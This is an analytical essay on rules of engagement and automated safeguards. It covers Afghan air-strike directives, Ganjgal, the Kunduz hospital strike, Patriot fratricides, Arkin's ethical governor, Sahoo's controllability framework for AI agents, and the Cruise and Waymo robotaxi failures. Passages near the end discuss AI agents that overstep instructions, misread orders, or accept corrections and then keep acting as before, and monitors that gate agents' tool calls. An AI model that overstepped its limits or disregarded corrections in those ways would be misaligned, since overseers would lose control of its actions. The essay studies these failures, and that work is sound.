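General Stanley McChrystal took command of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan on 15 June 2009. The month before, US aircraft had bombed the village of Garani during a long firefight, killing at least 26 civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), a military inquiry found the strikes lawful but recommended that troops facing no direct or imminent threat put avoiding civilian casualties first. Following the law more closely would not have prevented the deaths, so McChrystal restricted his forces more than the law required.

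In his tactical directive of 1 July, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Directive Re-emphasizes Protecting Afghan Civilians*, he warned against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians and alienating the population. He directed commanders "to scrutinize and limit" the use of force such as close air support (air attacks on enemies near friendly troops) against homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. They could bomb residential compounds only under very limited conditions.

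According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), officials said the goal was to reserve close air support for American, NATO or Afghan units in imminent danger of being overrun. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. to limit air power in Afghanistan* (2009) adds that troops would have to break off fights with militants hiding among villagers. A military spokesman, Rear Admiral Gregory Smith, said insurgents were already firing from villagers' homes to provoke a heavier response.

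The directive still allowed self-defence, and Defense Update noted that commanders could protect the lives of troops in direct combat. But under the published text, they could do so only if they found that no other options were available, which made the exception harder to apply. An officer who received a request for artillery had to judge both how much danger the troops were in and whether they could escape it some other way. An officer far from the fighting could easily imagine that a unit was able to withdraw.

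### Civilian deaths and later attacks

McChrystal's reasoning implies that killing civilians leads to more insurgent attacks, which researchers can test. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) used military records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties in Afghanistan over 15 months. The researchers matched districts with similar earlier trends in violence, then compared what happened after international forces had harmed civilians in some of them. A typical incident led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

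The political scientist Jason Lyall reached a different conclusion about the cause in the working paper *Bombing to Lose?*, which covers nearly 23,000 airstrikes and shows of force between 2006 and 2011. For at least 90 days after an airstrike, insurgent attacks increased near the bombed location compared with similar locations that had not been bombed. But civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Lyall suggested that insurgents attacked to show that the bombing had not weakened their resolve.

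Both studies compare places that commanders did not choose at random, so hidden differences between those places could account for some of the results. Both find that bombing has harmful delayed effects, which is a reason to restrict it. If Lyall is right, though, even a strike that kills only fighters can lead to more attacks, and a rule about homes and civilians is based on the wrong feature of the strike. The moral case for the directive does not depend on whether strikes lead to more attacks. The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 596 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2009, down from 828 in 2008, although the directive was in force for only half of 2009.

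### Ganjgal

On 8 September 2009, about 100 Afghan soldiers, border police and American advisers walked towards the village of Ganjgal, near the Pakistani border, to meet its elders. Between 100 and 150 fighters ambushed the patrol and killed five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter, according to Combined Joint Task Force-82's *Ganjgal investigation findings released* (2010).

Christopher Amore, a former Army captain, reconstructs the calls for help in a law journal article, *Rules of Engagement* (2013). The fighters had surrounded Lieutenant Michael Johnson and three other Americans. Johnson radioed the coordinates of enemy positions and asked for artillery. Dakota Meyer, a Marine who later received the Medal of Honor for his part in the battle, said that the operations centre refused because the target was too close to the village. Johnson replied that he would die without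 the artillery. All four men were killed. Captain Will Swenson, trapped outside the village, made perhaps nine or ten more calls for fire before giving up. Helicopters arrived about 45 minutes later.

The troops blamed McChrystal's directive. Army investigators rejected this explanation, according to *Did Fratricide Fears Stop Fire Support at Ganjgal?* (2010), and blamed the battalion's operations centre, whose officers had failed to "competently track the battle". The centre had allowed four artillery salvoes in the first minutes and refused every later request. *Ganjgal Investigation Shows Lack of Support from 10th Mountain* (2010) quotes the finding that the battalion's operations, intelligence and fire support officers were not continuously in the room. A sergeant responsible for fire support and an Air Force controller tried to send help early in the fight, but officers above them overruled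 both.

This evidence suggests that the directive's text did not forbid the fire, but the directive may still have influenced the decision through what people thought it required. Colonel Richard Hooker, who led the investigation, also found that leaders at Ganjgal believed during and after the battle that the rules constrained them, although one of the officers the Army reprimanded denied feeling constrained. If the centre refused the fire because of the village, it read the directive too narrowly, applying the restriction but overlooking the exception for troops in direct combat.

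Fear of hitting friendly troops may also explain the refusals, since one officer said he did not know exactly where those troops or the village were. That worry would have been reasonable under any rules, but the centre was partly responsible for it, because keeping track of those positions was its job. The lack of information and the restrictive rule probably reinforced each other, since an officer who cannot tell whether an exception applies will tend to follow the restriction.

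### The ban on adding restrictions

McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, replaced the directive on 1 August 2010. Retired Air Force general Tad Oelstrom told RFE/RL that there was "very little difference" between the two approaches. But Petraeus put more emphasis on self-defence. In a significant change, he also barred subordinate commanders from restricting the guidance further without his approval, according to DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* (2010).

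The standing US rules require commanders at most to report a restriction they add, but Petraeus required them to get permission first. Requiring permission makes sense when each level of command has a reason to add a margin of safety. Suppose the top commander forbids firing within 200 metres of a house, a brigade extends that to 300, and a battalion to 400. A platoon under attack must then follow a limit that the top commander never chose.

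The ban could stop a battalion from issuing a stricter written rule, but it could do little about an officer who read the existing rule strictly and refused fire support. Such a refusal adds no new rule for a superior to approve, and the people who could show that it was wrong may be dead. Petraeus seems to have relied on commanders' judgement to prevent this. In the statement published by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, he acknowledged that senior commanders "cannot anticipate every engagement" and asked tactical commanders to follow his intent as well as the letter of the directive. McChrystal had asked for much the same thing two months before Ganjgal.

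### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured the northern city of Kunduz in late September 2015, and US Special Forces helped Afghan troops retake it. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity also known as Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma hospital there and had given US officials its correct coordinates. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that the military had entered them in its "No Strike List", a database of places that forces must not attack.

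In the early hours of 3 October, an AC-130U gunship went to support an Afghan force. Its intended target was a Taliban-controlled building about 400 metres from the hospital. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, told reporters that November how the crew had confused the two. The gunship had taken off early for an emergency, so the crew had missed its usual briefing. A suspected missile threat then pushed the aircraft away from the city, where its targeting system became less accurate. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the system pointed to an open field, and they mistook the hospital, a large building nearby that fitted the description from the ground, for the target.

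The crew could have corrected their mistake when the gunship flew closer and the same coordinates led to the right building, but they trusted the description and turned the weapons back to the building they had first seen. The American commander on the ground could see neither building. At night the crew could see no red cross or red crescent on the hospital, and they did not have ready access to the No Strike List.

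One more check could have stopped the attack. According to Campbell, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters a minute before firing. The headquarters had the No Strike List, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it. The procedure lacked what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, because nothing forced anyone to compare the target with the list before the gun fired. Software could have made that comparison instantly, as the monitor does with the addresses in Ruth's mail.

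The gunship opened fire at about 2:08. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) staff began calling US officials at about 2:19, but it was unclear at first which side was attacking the hospital, and the message had to pass through several levels of command. The ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. CENTCOM judged that several people took inadequate steps in those 19 minutes. The investigation counted at least 30 dead. MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

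### Whose self-defence?

NATO had ended its combat mission in Afghanistan in December 2014. The American troops who stayed could still fire to protect themselves and, in some circumstances, Afghan partners in serious danger, but they no longer had general authority to attack the Taliban. Whether they could strike a building therefore depended as much on the reason for the strike as on what the building was.

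Officials changed their explanation of that reason, and each version described a less immediate threat than the one before. On the day of the attack, a military spokesman said that the aircraft had fired at people threatening American forces. Two days later, Campbell corrected this, saying that Afghan troops had reported being under fire and had asked for air support. In his November account, the Afghans had been planning to clear the Taliban building and had asked the Americans to be ready to support them from the air.

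Even an accurate strike on the Taliban building would have counted as defence only if people there were attacking the Afghan force or about to do so. A plan to raid the building does not show that they were. If troops may shell a position because their partners intend to storm it, and call this protecting the partners, almost any attack qualifies as defence. Troops can then use the formal self-defence exception to get around the limits on their mission, as Corn feared after Fallujah. This is hard to notice from outside because the strikes look like ordinary fighting, and few people would have asked what authority the crew had if it had hit the right building.

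Campbell concluded that certain personnel had failed to comply with both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Mistaken identity alone cannot explain this finding, because the captain of Vincennes also destroyed the wrong target, yet investigators found that he had applied the rules correctly. A mistake becomes a violation when people skip checks that the rules require, or when they would have had no authority to fire even if what they believed had been true.

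### Discipline after Kunduz

The investigation identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline. Campbell dealt with the 12 who were still in Afghanistan. He removed one officer from command and sent five people out of the country, and others received letters of reprimand, formal counselling or retraining. He passed five cases, including the removed officer's, to commanders in the United States, who issued more reprimands and had boards review three crew members' flight certification. All these measures were administrative, so there was no criminal trial. CENTCOM pointed out that a reprimand can still end an officer's chances of promotion.

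The commanders chose these measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed. They also declined to call the attack a war crime, a label that CENTCOM said is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) notes that this conflicts with some interpretations of international law. On a broader reading, it can be enough that someone was reckless, knowing of a serious risk to civilians and firing anyway. The crew did not know that the building was a hospital, but someone could still have recklessly ignored signs that it might be the wrong target.

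After Ganjgal, the Army reprimanded two officers, according to Amore, or three, according to Truthout's *Officers Absent as Afghan Ambush Killed Five US Troops*. The Army was therefore willing to punish people for failing to provide fire as well as for firing wrongly. Without that risk, officers who expect punishment only for killing civilians have a reason to refuse every doubtful request.

### What punishment can change

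Punishment mainly affects later decisions that people make knowingly. An officer tempted to call an attack self-defence may reconsider if colleagues have lost their commands for doing so. The gunship's crew faced no such decision, because they believed they were firing at the Taliban. The prospect of a reprimand might have made them recheck the coordinates, but they would still have lacked the No Strike List, which had not been loaded into the aircraft.

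| Failure | What the decision-maker believes | What is most likely to prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a rule too narrowly | "The rules forbid this" | Training on the exceptions, and a quick appeal against refusals |
| Stretching an exception | "This counts as self-defence" | A narrower definition, review of successful strikes, and punishment |
| Breaking a rule by mistake | "This is the permitted target" | An automatic check of the target, and better equipment |

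Harsher penalties for mistakes can also do harm. People who fear for their careers are slower to report an error, and at Kunduz more people died with every minute of delay. They may refuse more requests to protect themselves. In the model from the Gulf cases, this raises the threshold for firing at anyone, including real attackers.

Investigations are better suited to finding a missing check than to deterring anyone. The Kunduz investigators interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, enough to trace the error from the cockpit to the headquarters. Investigating an AI agent that overstepped its instructions would also be more useful for finding a missing check than for deterrence, since the agent has no career to lose but usually leaves a detailed log. But investigators can examine only the cases that someone reports. A destroyed hospital and five dead Americans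 were impossible to overlook, but a refusal of fire support that led to no deaths, or a strike that stretched an exception to the rules but hit the Taliban, would probably never have reached an investigator.

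## Patriot batteries in 2003 and proposals to write rules of engagement into machines

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice reported enemy missiles that did not exist, and the soldiers supervising it believed the reports. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three crew members. The software made the initial error in these cases, whereas at Kunduz a gunship's crew misidentified a building and no software checked its position against the list of protected sites. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado had followed their rules of engagement, which is a problem for proposals to make weapons safe by programming them with such rules.

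### How Patriot decides to fire

A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The crew in the control station then decide whether the rules of engagement allow them to attack it.

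*Patriot Wars* (2017), by the Army psychologist John Hawley, describes the system's two modes. Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The modes resemble default-deny and default-allow, respectively.

Engineers took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse with one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Because the mode appeared to succeed, the Army came to rely on it. Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, warned about this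 kind of automation in a 1992 paper. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles, and its computer displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The Tornado did not respond to the friend-or-foe signal, and the crew fired. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to attack anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, and the British board of inquiry found that they had complied, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). US investigators called the shot "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

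Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so their permission to fire was narrow on paper. In practice, it covered anything the computer labelled an anti-radiation missile, so whoever set the criteria for that label in effect decided how much the rules of engagement permitted. The criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

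The friend-or-foe check should have caught the error. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code and a simpler unencrypted one. The battery could check the encrypted code, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes, possibly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power without any indication in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for a failed transponder but could use it only if they knew about the failure. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

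Because of the missing equipment, the crew also had to relay messages to and from headquarters through a neighbouring battery. They had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence, though *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. They read the computer's label correctly but it was false, whereas the Vincennes's crew had misread accurate data.

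### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This arrangement was in place when Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 flew near Karbala while returning to its aircraft carrier.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find White's jet. If this account is right, the safeguard failed because the order to prepare the launchers also permitted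 them to fire.

According to US Central Command's differing summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre ordered the launch. The matching reports made everyone more confident, but the two batteries were the same kind of system and could make the same kind of error, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. The public documents do not establish which account is correct.

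The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. The new rule overcorrected for rules that had been too permissive, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

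### The recommended fixes

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

US batteries made eleven engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every flight had passed within range of a battery, Patriot would have wrongly attacked only about one in 20,000. Even with an error rate that low, the share of mistaken engagements was high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Designers had built the largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, in which most objects approaching a battery would be hostile.

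The board recommended repairing the encrypted friend-or-foe system, which had also performed badly in exercises, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It wanted air-defence systems to share data because a battery could be "very much alone". It also recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support this. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended two more remedies for the Tornado: having controllers test every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and having a cockpit warning come on for every type of transponder failure.

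Most of these changes improve identification, as Fogarty's proposals did after Vincennes. Operator control is a less certain remedy. In tests of upgraded Patriot software in 2006, Hawley still saw frequent attacks on friendly aircraft, or conditions that could lead to them, although poorly trained test crews were partly responsible. He argues that people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. He wrote in 2017 that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. More supervision can also be the wrong choice, because a mass missile attack could overwhelm operators who check every shot.

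### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed software that would check a robot's attacks against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin hoped robots might eventually treat people more humanely in battle than soldiers do, because robots feel no fear or anger. He argued that they only had to do better than soldiers, who sometimes commit crimes.

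The governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its weapons, much as the monitor sits between Ruth's agent and the mail system. It uses two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come from the rules of engagement for the mission. Let *F* be the active prohibitions and *O* the active obligations. A proposed attack passes this stage only if

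no rule in F forbids it, and at least one rule in O requires it.

The second condition makes the governor deny lethal force by default, so it blocks even a lawful attack if the mission does not require it. Despite their name, obligations never start an attack, because the governor examines only attacks the controller has proposed.

Each rule is a logical formula. One prohibition applies if the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark. The robot stores the laws of war permanently, and changing them takes two people's permission. Rules of engagement last for one mission. Commanders also set beforehand how certain the robot must be about what the target is. If the robot is less certain than that, it may not attack, but it could move to get a better look.

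An attack that passes these tests must also keep expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit that depends on the target's importance. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and finds every release position from which it would destroy the target. It discards positions that break a prohibition and, from the rest, picks the one with the least expected harm. If that harm exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and it blocks the attack if no weapon meets the limit.

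Arkin's prototype ranked targets by importance from 1 to 5. It allowed no collateral damage for a target ranked 1, low damage for 2, medium damage for 3 or 4, and high damage for 5. These values were hypothetical. Lawyers usually treat proportionality as a standard, but the prototype made it a rule, so someone has to decide before the mission how much civilian harm each class of target can justify.

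### What the governor demonstrated

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place where a bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

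Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. Arkin's team had called accurate identification "a major assumption" of the research. The simulations therefore showed that the software could apply its rules to correct facts, but not that a robot could establish those facts in a war. Arkin's 2007 report, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, described the work as "very preliminary". Arkin and others later adapted the design to help people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers understand each other.

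A governor on the Patriot battery would probably have approved the attack on the Tornado, because the computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which the rules allowed the crew to destroy. The certainty threshold could have stopped the shot, but only if the computer had given its classification a low certainty.

### Schieman's objection

Even with perfect identification, a machine might not be able to follow the laws of war. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that this is because laws range from exact instructions to abstract principles and rely on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning depends on how a community uses them. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses at sea and in the air, so the rule's strictness depends almost entirely on that word.

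His third reason is that most laws cannot be applied one at a time. The law protects medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles even if they seemed to be giving medical care, partly because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. An unmarked vehicle is not a prohibited target, but attacking it defeats the law's purpose of protecting the wounded, so a soldier has to weigh that purpose against the mission. The governor would check whether the vehicle met the formula for a protected one, and a formula based on markings would leave out both the law's purpose and the mission.

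Schieman raises, and has some sympathy for, the objection that a machine need not understand the law as long as it behaves lawfully. A system trained on examples of lawful conduct might never represent a law explicitly and still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. He answers that such a system might learn only something close to the real rule, such as a ban on targeting civilians that fails in unusual circumstances, and that its developers could not inspect it to check. He also doubts that it would cope with situations unlike its training. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert.

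The reply is right that victims of an unlawful attack gain nothing from the attacker's understanding of the law. It is also unfair to demand a guarantee from machines that no army can give for its soldiers. Language models have become much better at interpreting vague instructions since Schieman wrote, and he allowed for that possibility. But complying with a flawed rule can still do harm, as it did when the Patriot crew followed its rules and killed two airmen. One advantage of explicit rules is that people can read them and find mistakes before anyone fires, as they could have done with the missile criteria. Under either approach, an army still needs to test whether the machine identifies targets correctly in the place where it will be used.

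### Vestner's proposal

In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published by the Lieber Institute, Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy instead proposed rules of engagement that would mainly govern the people who use AI. The rules could set where operators may use a system, what tasks they may give it, and whether a person must control it directly or only supervise it. They could also state when the system should alert its operator to something unexpected, when the operator must ask a superior, and when a changed algorithm needs a new legal review.

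Vestner argues that rules of engagement suit AI because they combine legal, political and military concerns, and because commanders can write them for one mission and change them as it develops. National and NATO policies are much vaguer. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's requirement of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". US air-defence systems such as Patriot had to meet a similarly vague requirement, "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined the phrase, and it had little effect on how the Army designed or used the systems.

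A rule like those Vestner describes could have banned automatic mode for a battery without a direct link to headquarters. The ban might have prevented the loss of the F/A-18 if the launch was unintended, but it would also have weakened the battery's defence against ballistic missiles. His proposed alerts are less reliable, because a system can report only what it detects as unexpected, and the Patriot computer detected nothing unusual about the Tornado.

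Governments have struggled to agree on much more than general principles. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* says a UN expert group was aiming for consensus by 2026 on a draft for a possible legal instrument on autonomous weapons. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of about 80 states at a 2026 conference in Spain on military AI signed recommendations that included closer risk assessment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if states let a system's probability estimates replace legal judgement. A certainty threshold like Arkin's could have this effect if commanders treated a high score as proof that an attack was lawful.

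### Permissions that shrink as control weakens

Newer military systems use AI agents that interpret instructions in ordinary language, make plans and call tools. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) identifies six ways people can lose control of these agents. For example, an agent may misinterpret an order, or accept a correction and then behave much as before. Many small actions, each authorised, can also add up to an irreversible result.

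Sahoo proposes a budget to address the last problem. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1, and the agent must stop and ask a person once the total reaches a limit set by the commander. This helps against gradual commitment, but a single missile launch can do all the harm at once, so launches would need a separate rule.

The framework also uses six measures of how well people control the agent, such as whether it responds to corrections and whether its beliefs match the operator's. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one measure cannot make up for a bad one on another. If the score is below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.4, it needs approval for each action, and below 0.2 it can do nothing on its own. Software outside the agent enforces these limits, as in some experiments with office agents.

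Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of them treat it as real. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it, and the score drops to 0.58. All eight may then take only reversible actions until the commander resets the noncompliant drone's beliefs. Nobody has shown that the measures would work this neatly in a real operation.

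The score for shared beliefs fell at first because the drones' beliefs differed from those of their commander, who suspected that the data was false. In the Patriot control station, the computer reported a missile and the crew believed it, so the score would have shown almost perfect agreement when they fired at the Tornado.

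## Driverless taxis in San Francisco: when no listed response fits

Sahoo's framework would restrict drones to reversible actions when their operators lose control of them. The nearest equivalent for a driverless taxi is to stop, but stopping can also do harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, taxis run by Alphabet's company Waymo stood still at junctions and blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles. A taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, made the opposite mistake in the city in October 2023, when it drove forward with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

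### Approved conditions and the safe stop

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker has designed it to drive itself. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has to approve this domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19144* describes an early one for Waymo, whose taxis could drive day or night, including in rain and fog, on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles per hour.

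Like the list for Ruth's office agent, the domain is a permission written in advance, and it excludes whatever it does not mention. But it lists driving conditions rather than actions, so the car's software still decides whether to overtake a bus or cross a junction. A change in the weather or the road can also put a car outside its domain, whereas Ruth's agent can go beyond its list only by attempting a call, which the monitor can block.

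In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. A ban on all freeways is crude, but a car can follow it with a map, whereas it would have to recognise construction zones to follow a ban on entering them.

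When a car can't continue, it needs a fallback action. Ruth's monitor can refuse a call and leave everything as it was, but a car moving at 30 miles per hour can't do that. Engineers call the state it should reach a minimal risk condition. The standard definition, from the engineering society SAE, is a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the remaining risk need not be minimal, despite the name.

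Cruise ranked its cars' faults in five levels, and how a car stopped depended on the level. With a minor fault, a car could keep working until the end of the day. With a more serious one, it would pull over to a safe place, and if it lost its main driving system completely, it would stop quickly in its lane. Cruise had a separate set of responses for collisions.

### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi without passengers and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

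Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the crash and its aftermath, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table combines Exponent's timings with Koopman's reconstruction. Time zero is when the taxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest a collision, but its software considers only conflicts with its own path |
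| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer right because something is in the road |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its software records a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a different fallback, which begins to stop the taxi |
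| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her. It also calculated that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had started braking as soon as she landed in its lane. Koopman is more critical, because the taxi had been tracking a pedestrian stuck in the next lane with a car approaching her. The second movement is less open to dispute. Exponent accepted that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

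### Why the taxi pulled over

The software chose its response based mainly on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. It had lost track of the pedestrian and no longer identified her as a person, but this did not affect the choice, because Cruise had designed the software to treat anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

The collision software misjudged where the impact was. Just before the impact, the laser sensors it relied on could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it. It therefore selected a response for a side collision, stopping in the outermost lane. This was less drastic than its response to a frontal collision with a person, which would have been to make an emergency stop and stay there.

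The taxi was already in that lane, so it might still have stayed there. But its map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the software determined that the taxi had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The taxi moved off after about a twentieth of a second. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

Pulling over is sensible after another car lightly hits the taxi from the side, because it gets the taxi out of traffic. It was dangerous here because someone was under the taxi. Fallback actions are safe only in the situations their designers designed them for, so the software has to recognise which situation it is in. Cruise's software had to do this immediately after a collision, when its information was least reliable.

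A fallback meant for a different problem limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement and made a wheel slip. The software detected that the wheels were turning at different rates, treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Without that stop, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records that she survived with severe injuries.

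### A narrow repair and a broader one

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying in part that the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covered 950 units of its driving system. According to the notice, the defect could recur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same crash would stay where it was.

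Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind the crash. The design itself was inadequate for what happened, and engineers could fix it for this crash without preparing it for the next unusual one. Koopman proposed a broader rule that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. He also argued that the taxi should have needed permission from Cruise's remote assistance staff to move. The staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over.

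Waiting can also cause problems. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars that stopped in the road and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged designers to get cars out of the way quickly. He considers a brief wait justified after a collision even if it disrupts traffic, but the wait will be brief only if someone is free to answer.

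### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. This was a listed response, and it generally worked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

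But a car would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

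Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed. This may have made remote help harder, although Waymo blamed the number of requests.

In January 2026 a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on 2 March. The official summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times.

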